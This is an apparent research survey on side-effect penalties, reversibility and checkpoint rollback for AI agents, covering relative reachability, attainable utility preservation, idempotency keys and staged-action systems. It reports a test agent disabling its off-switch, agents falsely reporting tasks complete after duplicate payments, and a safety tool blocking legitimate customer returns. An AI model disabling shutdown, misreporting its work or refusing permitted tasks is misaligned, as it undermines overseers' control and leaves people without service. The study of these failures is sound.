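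In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it there.

In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still intact, so there is nothing to penalize. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step. The agent can catch the delayed effect by predicting two futures, one in which it puts the vase on the belt and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing at all. Comparing them reveals the broken vase, but the agent needs a model of the world good enough to predict both.

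Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats counts as no loss. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define such a default for every kind of task.

### Measuring what the agent has lost

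The deviation measures depend on how easily one state can be reached from another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

```
R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γ^N ]
```

where π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under that policy. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest achievable probability of ever getting from x to y.

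The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

```
d(x; b) = 1 − R(x; b)
```

Relative reachability instead counts how many states have become harder to reach:

```
d(x; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 )
```

The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The "max" means only losses count, so making one state easier to reach cannot offset making another harder to reach.

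Suppose a room contains two vases that nobody can repair once they break. There are four states, and with γ = 1 every reachability is either 1 or 0:

| From | To both intact | To only vase 1 intact | To only vase 2 intact | To both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 intact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 intact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

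Let the baseline be the state with both vases intact. The simple measure gives 1 − 0 = 1 whether the agent breaks only vase 2 or both vases. The penalty reaches its maximum with the first broken vase, so it gives an agent that has broken one no reason to avoid breaking more.

Relative reachability compares the rows of the table. After one vase is broken, two of the four states are unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2. After two are broken, three states are unreachable and the penalty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4.

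This only partly solves the problem. In a room with a hundred vases, each one that breaks halves the number of states still reachable, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. An agent that has already broken ten vases therefore has almost no reason to spare the other ninety.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small grid worlds. In addition to the sushi and the vase on the belt, they used a puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's path. The quickest solution is to push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. The agent can also push it to the side, which takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. These are the results with discounting:

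| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Simple | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Simple | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

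The simple measure fails the box puzzle because both solutions are strictly irreversible. Even if the agent pushes the box back from the side, it ends up standing on the other side of the box, so it never returns to exactly the same state. Both solutions incur the full penalty, so the agent takes the quicker one. With the starting-state baseline, the same measure passes the sushi test only because the agent can't get back to the start whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choice.

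A badly chosen penalty can be worse than none. In the world with the vase on the belt, an agent without a penalty achieved 98 percent of the best possible score, while an agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored zero. The successes are also somewhat overstated, because for each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. A designer would not have that score outside a test world.

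### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task, and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

```
penalty(s, a)   = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |
scale(s)        = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)
adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)
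```

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping a vase on its shelf and keeping the floor dry, and could collect 10 points for each if it did nothing now. If it knocks the vase over, it could collect 0 points for the vase and 10 for the floor. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the setting Turner and colleagues used, knocking over the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.335.

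The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually thirty at a time, and found that as few as five were enough. They attribute this to a correlation between goals. For example, a broken machine hinders almost any plan that involves it, including plans nobody has thought of yet. The method also takes less computation than relative reachability, which requires comparing a million pairs of states when there are a thousand states.

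The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains are penalized as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that expects to be switched off from disabling the switch, because doing so would let it pursue every goal for longer. Penalizing gains gives the agent a reason to accept being switched off, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can also discourage improvements people would welcome.

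Delayed effects also matter. In one test, someone switches the agent off after two steps unless it disables the switch. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, staying on forever scores 250 points on an auxiliary goal of not being switched off. Doing nothing for one step still scores 249, because the agent could disable the switch in the next step. A one-step comparison therefore penalizes disabling the switch by only 1 point, whereas a comparison with shutdown would penalize it by 250. The agent disabled the switch when the method predicted only one step ahead, but left it alone when the method predicted nine.

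The version with prediction achieved the best outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' test worlds, while relative reachability did so in three. This comparison is better evidence about the baseline and the treatment of gains than about auxiliary goals, because this version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would have passed all five with their baseline and their treatment of gains.

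### Learning the way back

The methods so far need a map of the possible states, or at least good predictions, but an agent can also learn from experience which actions it can undo. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with two policies, one that attempts a task and a reset policy that tries to return everything to the start. Before each action, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterward, which in the simplest case is the probability of getting back. If the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

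The set of permitted states grows as the reset policy improves. A simulated robot on a cliff can go closer to the edge once it has learned to walk back. If the reset policy fails repeatedly, a person has to put the robot back. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold reduced such interventions by 78 percent without lengthening training. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method eventually reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many interventions.

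Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their method. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although replacing a broken wine glass costs more than picking up a block. Because the reset policy aims for the starting state, the method also has the weaknesses of the starting-state baseline.

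Other researchers have tried to learn irreversibility from the order in which things happen. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a function h that gives higher values to states that tend to occur later. Since random actions often break vases but never repair them, states with more broken vases receive higher values. The penalty for moving from state s to state s′ is

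```
β · max( h(s′) − h(s), 0 )
```

This measure fits the hundred vases example better than relative reachability does, because it penalizes breaking a hundred vases about a hundred times as much as breaking one. But it depends on whose actions the function learned from. Rahaman and colleagues mention kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. A function trained on a kintsugi master's work might learn that vases tend to become whole. Rahaman and colleagues therefore used random actions, but these may never reach the interesting parts of a complicated world.

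In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate whether an agent can return to an earlier state by training a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the network can predict the order with near certainty, there is probably no way back from the later state to the earlier one. They prove that the probability of returning from a new state to an old one is at most twice the chance of seeing the old state after the new one. If that chance is 2 percent, an agent that keeps behaving as it does now has at most a 4 percent probability of returning. A better policy might still find a way back. The network could also classify a reversible step as irreversible because the agent always acts in the same order, such as visiting the kitchen before the hall.

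The agent can use the network's estimate as a penalty, or it can reject any action that seems too hard to reverse and choose another. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that in simple artificial tasks, agents learned policies that never failed and had no side effects, even without access to the task's reward. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this approach for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and applying the same threshold everywhere. Its method instead estimates from experience how often the agent returns to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback.

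### Reachable by whom, and at what cost?

These measures are based on what the agent can reach, which may differ from what people can reach. Suppose an agent changes the password to the wholesaler's archive and keeps the new one in its memory. The agent can still open, move or restore every file, so it has lost none of its own options, but the wholesaler is locked out. Anyone applying the reachability view to rollback therefore has to specify whose options count, as Waghmare and Sufi do by asking who has the authority to restore the old state.

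Being able to reach a state is also of little use if getting there does serious damage. Discounting accounts for the number of steps but not for the harm they do. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a state that is one step away, but that step has a large negative reward. Among office tasks, miclchen mentions withdrawing a job offer, which takes one email but does lasting damage to trust.

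A earlier state can also become unreachable simply because time passes. According to miclchen, Gmail lets users cancel a sent email for 30 seconds, and Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. If an email is sent at 10:00:00, the wholesaler can still cancel it at 10:00:20 but not at 10:00:40. An operator who relies on the reachability view has to know these deadlines.

### Which states should count?

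Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the result depends on how finely someone has divided the world into states. Suppose one vase can stand in ten positions and another is glued to the floor. Each can also be broken, which gives 11 × 2 = 22 combinations. Breaking the movable vase puts 20 of them out of reach, while breaking the glued one puts 11 out of reach. The measure therefore penalizes breaking the movable vase almost twice as much, even if the glued one is an heirloom.

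Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from people's feedback. This would help, but it gives up some of the method's appeal, which was that nobody had to list what mattered.

A further difficulty arises when the wholesaler has to decide about the two hundred pumps that the customer ordered at 49.44 euros. Suppose the order can be on hold, honored, renegotiated or canceled for good. All four states are reachable from "on hold", but from each of the others only that state itself is reachable, so every decision carries the same penalty of 3/4. The wholesaler can avoid the penalty only by leaving the order on hold, which keeps the customer waiting for the pumps.

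The agent's reward formula allows it to give up options when a decision is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. But then the task reward determines when that happens, and the designer introduced the penalty because the task reward might be wrong.

### Harm that can be reversed

Waghmare and Sufi caution that an action someone can compensate for may still hurt people before the compensation arrives, so they do not treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity. For example, if an agent wrongly suspends a worker's pay for two weeks, the company can later pay the full amount and correct its records, but by then the worker may have missed the rent and borrowed money to buy food.

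Whether the reachability view counts this harm as irreversible depends on how much of the past the description of a state includes. If it includes everything that has happened, a defender of the view could call the harm irreversible because nobody can give the worker those two weeks back. But then every action is irreversible, since no earlier state can ever return. If the description leaves out the past, the two weeks of hardship disappear from the calculation as soon as the money arrives. Whoever applies the view has to decide which parts of the past to include, and that decision is a judgment about what matters to people.

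Some irreversible changes are good. A company that permanently deletes customer data it no longer needs gives up the option of using it but removes the risk of theft. The reachability view is therefore more convincing as a reason for caution when people are unsure what they want than as a complete definition of safety.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent with access to email and a company's files can bring about far more states than anyone could list in a table. Recent work on such agents therefore mostly labels the actions an agent can take instead of calculating which states are reachable.

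Zhai and colleagues build their theory on the reachability idea. They argue that every irreversible action permanently shrinks the set of outcomes an agent can still deliver, and that a better planner or a more capable model cannot restore the lost outcomes. Designers can only change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. As a rough guide, Zhai and colleagues calculate the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have effects the agent can exactly undo. This share is easy to compute but can mislead because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool.

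They tested a recovery method on agents whose users changed their minds midway, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The method returns to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and cannot be exactly undone. It then reverses or compensates for what followed and plans again from there. In the main test, with the model DeepSeek-V3, a language model rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5:

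| Response to the change | Average quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without going back | 2.78 | 0 |
| Return to before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

The difference in quality between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance, so going back to the earliest conflict saved a lot of work with little or no loss of quality. But the tools were simulated, and each came with a correct label for how reversible it was. A company using real tools would have to work out those labels itself.

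*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and automatically raises the penalty weight λ after a bad outcome.

*POLAR* applies reachability most directly. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tools could reverse it and how much would be lost. Before the agent calls a tool, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the effect. If it finds one, it scores the sequence from 0 to 1 based on its weakest step. It refuses the call if it finds no sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

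*POLAR* tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and average task success rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weaker models on airline tasks. Success for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model on airline tasks, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on shop tasks.

It is also unclear whether the search for a way back helped. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version that refused nearly every change raised one weak model's success by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Task success does not measure how much harm the refusals prevented, so the method may have benefits not reflected in these figures.

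In the shop, the program most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 150 returns. Customers return goods to undo a purchase, so the program prevented them from reversing one action because it could find no way to reverse the return.

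## What happens when the agent is restored and the outside world is not

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays a supplier's invoice for 2,000 euros, and its computer crashes a second later. The wholesaler restores a checkpoint from one minute earlier. Every file, message and plan is exactly as it was, including the entry "invoice approved, payment pending". The agent carries on and pays the supplier again.

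Whether the restored state was safe depends on the view taken. Someone who applies the recorded-state view only to the agent and its workspace could call it safe, since every part matches an earlier consistent state. Elnozahy and colleagues would not, because they require a restored state to agree with what the outside world has already seen. On the compensation view, the state was unsafe even before the second payment, because the wholesaler's records showed an open invoice that the bank had already paid. On the low-hazard view, restoring the agent increased the hazard, because a crashed agent cannot make payments.

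### What current checkpoints save

Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems that save and restore agents. They sorted the checkpoints into three groups, depending on whether each one mainly saves the framework's own state, the workspace or a whole virtual machine.

LangGraph saves framework state after each step the agent takes. When a user returns to an earlier step, LangGraph keeps everything up to that point and runs the later steps again, including their tool calls. If one of those calls made a payment, the agent makes the payment again.

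According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the general-purpose agent Hermes saves the workspace by copying the project's files just before it edits them or runs a destructive command. It does this at most once per folder in each turn of the conversation. It skips files larger than 10 megabytes and takes no checkpoints when working inside a container. Checkpointing is off by default because most users never use it.

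By default, a Hermes rollback skips any file that has changed since the agent last wrote to it. This preserves other people's edits but can also leave the agent's mistake in place. Suppose the agent enters the wrong price for the pump, 49.44 euros, and a colleague then adds a valve to the price list. Hermes leaves the whole file alone, so the wrong price stays. The user can force a full restore, which brings back the old price but deletes the valve entry.

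E2B saves the agent's whole cloud virtual machine and can later start a new one from the copy. The copy does not include anything the agent framework stores elsewhere, or the mailboxes and bank accounts the agent has used. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for tying external effects to checkpoints in any of the systems they reviewed.

### Five ways an accurate restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues describe five ways in which an accurate restore can leave the agent in a situation that no run without a rollback would produce:

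- **Incomplete internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, it may save a note that a settings file passed its checks, but not the file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from an old template, and the agent uses it unchecked.
- **Inconsistent checkpoint.** The checkpoint combines parts from different moments, such as a conversation in which the tests have passed and program code from before the repair.
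- **External mismatch.** The outside world has changed since the checkpoint. A restored list of recipients may include an employee who has since left, and the agent then sends that person confidential documents.
- **Divergent replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets a different result. If a program is tested with a random selection of tests, the second selection may miss the defect that the first one found.
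- **Unrecorded external effect.** The agent has changed something outside, but the restore erases its record of having done so. It may request a new password for a cloud service, crash before noting it, and request another one after the restore. The first password still works, but nobody is keeping track of it.

To find out how common these failures are, they ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all, using the language model DeepSeek-V4. The tasks came from two benchmarks and included programming, configuring computers and querying databases. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own tools and looked for the five failures. They counted a failure only if it involved something that could change the outcome of the task. The table gives the share of each system's runs that had each failure, calculated from their counts. CrewAI is another agent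 framework.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
| External mismatch | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

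The systems take their checkpoints at different moments, so the table is not a ranking. E2B had neither of the first two failures, which suggests that a larger checkpoint can solve the internal problems. But half of the E2B runs diverged on replay, and in 16 percent the restored agent relied on something in the outside world that had changed.

These rates measure how often a restore makes harm possible, whether or not harm follows. A replay that takes a different path may reach an equally good result. But when Wu and colleagues picked 30 of the failures and tried to exploit them, they succeeded every time.

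Unrecorded external effects look rare, mainly because most of the tasks chosen involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few had lasting effects on an outside service. The rate could be much higher for an agent that pays invoices all day.

### Why the order of acting and recording does not matter

Wu and colleagues reproduced the double payment in LangGraph. A person approves an invoice, and LangGraph saves the approval. The next step pays the invoice and fetches a receipt, but LangGraph saves nothing more until the whole step is finished. If the step fails after making the payment, the latest checkpoint still shows an approved invoice awaiting payment. The restored agent then pays the invoice again under the same approval.

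One apparent solution is for the agent to record the payment before making it. An experiment tested this with 96 small workflows, made up of 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources. Each workflow had one version that acted first and one that recorded first. Each version was made to fail between the two operations and then restored from the latest checkpoint.

| Order | State after the failure | Typical mistake after the restore | Workflows that went wrong |
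|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | Paid, but not recorded | The agent pays again | 90 of 96 |
| Record, then act | Recorded, but not paid | The agent never pays | 93 of 96 |

The numbers show that neither order is safe. They are so high because the failure always happened at the worst moment, so they do not measure how often this would happen in practice.

The same saved state can follow from two different histories. If the agent pays before recording the payment, a checkpoint with the entry "payment pending" could come from a crash just before the payment or just after it. The restored agent should pay only in the first case, but it cannot tell from the checkpoint which case applies. If the agent records the payment first, the entry "paid" could also come from a crash before or after the payment. A bank that records a withdrawal before its cash machine dispenses the money has the same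 problem, since a crash in between leaves the customer with a lower balance and no cash.

The restored agent needs either information from outside the checkpoint to choose correctly or a way to make a wrong choice harmless. Another option is to limit the agent's external effects from the start.

### Holding actions back until the task is finished

An email that has not been sent cannot conflict with the state of a restored agent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a separate copy of the files, while its emails and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also tracks which results the agent used to produce which others. When the task is finished, it checks everything together, then either releases both the file changes and the outbox or discards both.

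Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one of Cordon's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to the technicians on duty. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the log files before anyone receives it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as checking each tool call separately or filtering the agent's output, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon has rules for. Cordon would not have stopped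 the wholesaler's wrong price unless someone had written a rule about prices or looked through the outbox.

With a person approving every risky task, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Staging requires nothing from the outside service, so it works with any email provider. But Cordon has to intercept every outgoing action, and it cannot hold back effects that a tool does not report. Like Gray's postponed actions, staging also fails when the next step depends on a reply.

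Even when staging works, it only postpones the problem that taking an action and recording it are separate steps. Cordon may release an email and crash before recording that it did so. It then resends the email only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. Otherwise, it marks the case for review.

### Treating each kind of action differently

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, carries out reversible actions, such as hotel or airline bookings, immediately so that the agent gets a real response, and cancels them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the task commits, and gives the agent only a notice that they are queued. It also waits until no earlier work on the same data can still arrive, so that two agents do not overwrite each other's changes.

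The difference from an ordinary restore was clear in a test with emails that should never have gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues called off tasks for five different reasons, such as a failed tool or outdated information, 100 times each:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
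| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labeled | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more programming for each tool. The last row shows that the protection depends on someone having labeled the tool correctly.

Restoring a checkpoint can work almost as well as Atomix. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, where 30 percent of tool calls hit a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving anything wrong behind, and checkpoint replay completed 16. Most of the other methods completed almost none. Atomix therefore seems to improve on a plain restore mainly when the agent has taken actions that can't be undone.

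For a single irreversible action, Atomix works without support from the service. If a task contains two, Atomix has to release one before the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. Atomix then stops and records which actions were sent and which were not. Mohammadi and colleagues, like Trofimov and Novikov, conclude that only the services can prevent this kind of partial failure.

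### Keeping a record that survives the rollback

Once an action has left the outbox, the agent needs a reliable record of it. *Agent libOS* writes an entry to permanent storage before it calls an outside service and another when the outcome is known. If it restarts and finds the first entry without the second, it treats the outcome as unknown and does not repeat the call.

Using two entries does not remove the gap between acting and recording, but it lets the restored agent detect when an outcome is uncertain. With a single entry, the agent would conclude that the invoice was either paid or unpaid, and it might be wrong. With two, it can stop and ask someone. In the case of the forgotten password, it can tell that a password may have been set and look for it.

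The record must be stored outside the recovery boundary. If the wholesaler keeps it in the folder that the checkpoint restores, the rollback erases it. The wholesaler can keep this record without the bank's help, but the record alone cannot resolve a payment whose outcome is unknown. To resolve it, the agent must be able to repeat the request safely or find out what happened to the first one.

### Making a repeat harmless

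A restored agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through is in much the same situation as an agent that lost its connection before the bank replied. Li (2026) studied that situation in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 runs with nine language models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

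How often the agents created duplicates depended on the fault. If a request had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked before trying again. If the request was still on its way when they checked, they created one in 56 percent of runs. If the network delivered a request twice, there was a duplicate in 74 percent of runs, because no error message appears and the agent has no reason to check.

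Unique request keys, also called idempotency keys, helped far more than better models did. At first, only two of the eleven kinds of request that could cause duplicates accepted a key. When Li made all eleven accept one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The agents used the keys in 98 percent of runs.

The remaining duplicates came from agents omitting the key on the first attempt or changing it on the second. In the runs with late requests, agents retried requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases an agent invented a new key for the second attempt, and both ended in a duplicate.

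A restored agent may no longer have its key. If it generated the key just before paying and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, it will generate a different one, and the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. The wholesaler can avoid this by deriving the key from the invoice number or storing it in the record that survives the rollback.

The agent may also decide differently the second time and try to pay 1,900 euros instead of 2,000. The simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe and rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. This prevents the second payment, but someone still has to work out which amount was correct.

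All of this depends on the service, which must store each key, act on it at most once, and return the original result when the request is repeated. It must also specify how long it keeps keys, because a repeat after that time can create a duplicate. *RetryBench* (2026) and similar tests can only measure how agents cope with services that lack these guarantees. *RetryBench* scores whether an agent was justified in retrying separately from whether a duplicate resulted, since a careless retry may do no harm by luck.

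### Asking the service what happened

If the service does not accept keys, the agent can ask whether the payment arrived. This works if the answer is final, but a payment missing from the bank's records now may still appear a minute later.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows how late a request may still take effect. The proof compares two situations. In one, the payment request is lost for good. In the other, it takes effect at a time δ after the agent stops waiting for a reply. Let λ be the time before a completed payment shows up in the bank's records. Suppose the agent's rule is good enough to get the invoice paid within a time T when the request is lost, which means that it must send a second request within T. If

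```
δ > T + λ
```

then both situations look the same to the agent until after it has sent the second request. It therefore sends one in both, and in the second situation the supplier gets paid twice. For example, if the agent always tries again within five minutes, a payment that takes effect after ten will be a duplicate. An agent that never tries again avoids this but leaves the invoice unpaid when the request was lost.

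Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. Li compared several waiting times, both with every late request arriving after 90 seconds and with delays varying between 40 seconds and two hours. Success means that everything happened exactly once. Times are in simulated minutes.

| Method | Success with a fixed delay | Success with a variable delay | Average time per run with a variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
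| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Key available for every request | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

For a service with a reliable limit of 90 seconds, waiting worked better than keys did the way the agents used them. When the delay was long and unpredictable, even waiting an hour was not enough.

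Being able to check a request can even do harm if people or agents trust the check too much. The strongest models had a duplicate rate of 13 percent with requests they could not check and 28 percent with requests they could check immediately. When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer, but otherwise they relied on a check that missed requests still in transit.

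An operator also cannot rely on the agent to report the problem. In the main experiment, the agent reported that the task was complete in 90 percent of the runs where a duplicate occurred.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a service would have to guarantee for its answer to be useful. The agent needs to know whether the answer is about one particular request or only the current state, how long changes take to appear, and how late an accepted request can still take effect. Without these guarantees, an answer of "not found" doesn't show that the agent can safely try again.

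A further experiment tested whether language models use such evidence well. In 58 pairs of runs, two models received the same facts about the task and the service, with or without a planning program's recommendation for the next step. A separate program blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. The models reached a result that the evidence showed to be complete and safe in 30 runs with the recommendation, compared with 9 without it.

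In another test without language models, three simpler methods solved 28 of 37 cases, as many as the planner. A company may therefore not need elaborate planning, but it does need to know how the service might behave. Zhu and colleagues gave their programs a complete list of the possibilities, which a real company rarely has. Even with that list, some cases stayed unresolved and had to go to a person.

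Mraz and colleagues would go further and have outside systems let agents prepare a change, check it and take it back before it becomes final. This would bring some outside services inside the recovery boundary, but only those whose owners agree to build this feature.

### What would settle the disagreement

Few studies of agents with lasting memory address these problems. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found 27 with a rollback mechanism, the fewest for any stage in the life of stored information, compared with 269 on retrieving it and 200 on writing it. The 27 include works that revert a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task or undo an external effect, and Ding and colleagues believe that the last of these is rarer still. Their survey centers on memory, so it does not fully count work on transactions.

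Argument can settle part of the disagreement between the views. Li also proves that if a service acts on each key at most once and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, an agent can repeat a request until it gets a reply without causing a duplicate. A checkpoint can then leave out the bank account and still be safe to resume as far as that payment is concerned, if the agent keeps the key. Without keys or a reliable answer from the bank, no checkpoint of the agent can guarantee this, however much of the agent's computer it includes.

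This covers only the danger of repeating an action. If the agent paid the wrong supplier, the wholesaler still has to ask for the money back. A defender of the recorded-state view could accept this and claim only that the agent is safe to restart. A defender of the compensation or no-action view would reply that the wholesaler wanted its money back. An experiment can't resolve this disagreement because it is about what "safe" should cover.

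Experiments could show how often leaving the outside world out of a checkpoint matters. Wu and colleagues cite a survey for the software company Kore.ai in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed an agent's action, but the figure does not measure how many of those reversals left effects in the outside world. A better test would use agents that regularly make payments, place orders and send messages through real services. Researchers would interrupt the agents at random, restore their checkpoints and compare the services' own records with those from uninterrupted runs. They would do this once with keys and reliable status answers and once without. If the records matched when the agents had that support, leaving the outside world out of a checkpoint would be a manageable risk wherever services offer it.

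## Who decides that a saved state is fit to resume from

Even if the bank accepts keys, so that a restored agent can't pay the same invoice twice, the wholesaler still has to choose which checkpoint to restore, and the newest one may contain work that someone has already rejected. Zhang and Liu (2026) reject the recorded-state view that a state that was consistent when saved remains safe to restore. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, they argue that a saved state's fitness depends on the failure, the current evidence and the rules in force, so someone or something has to judge it at recovery.

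### The newest state and the newest supported state

The paper's main example is an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A holds an approved version. The agent tries an edit and saves it as checkpoint B, but B fails a required check. A tool call then fails, and the agent has to recover. Starting over would repeat the approved work in A, and restoring the newest checkpoint would bring back the rejected edit in B. The agent should resume from A if the approval still applies and the rules allow another attempt.

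In slightly simplified notation, let C be the set of saved states, X the current state of the agent and its work, f the failure, E the available evidence and Π the policy, meaning the rules for resuming. Zhang and Liu distinguish two states:

```
s = the newest b in C
ℓ = the newest b in C for which Supported(b | X, f, E, Π) holds
```

In the example, the newest saved state s is B and the newest supported state ℓ is A.

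A supported state is not enough, because the next action may be unsafe. If the failed tool call was an email that may already have gone out, for example, A is still an approved version but a retry could send a duplicate. Zhang and Liu therefore grant permission for pairs, each made up of a starting point b and a next action r, such as retrying or making a new plan:

```
P = { (b, r) : b is in C, Supported(b | X, f, E, Π) holds,
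               and the policy allows r from b after f }
```

The system can also withhold continuation, which means that it halts or passes the case to a person. The set of correct decisions is

```
D = { (grant, b, r) : (b, r) is in P }
    ∪ { (withhold, no starting point, r) : the policy allows stopping by r }
```

The system can also correctly choose a supported state older than ℓ if the policy allows some action from that state. But it cannot always stop, because the policy sometimes requires it to continue, and D then contains no option to withhold.

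### How a good result can hide a bad choice

Suppose the system restores B anyway, and the agent repairs the document until it passes the check. The agent still resumed from a version that the policy had excluded. Someone who looks only at the final document, or who compares the restored file with the saved copy, would miss this, because the document passes and the two files match.

This matters if the final check doesn't fully cover the reason B was excluded. Suppose a manager rejected B because of an unauthorized discount, but the check only looks for a required heading. The agent could pass by adding the heading and leaving the discount in place. Conversely, if the system correctly halts, a test of task success counts the unfinished task as a failure.

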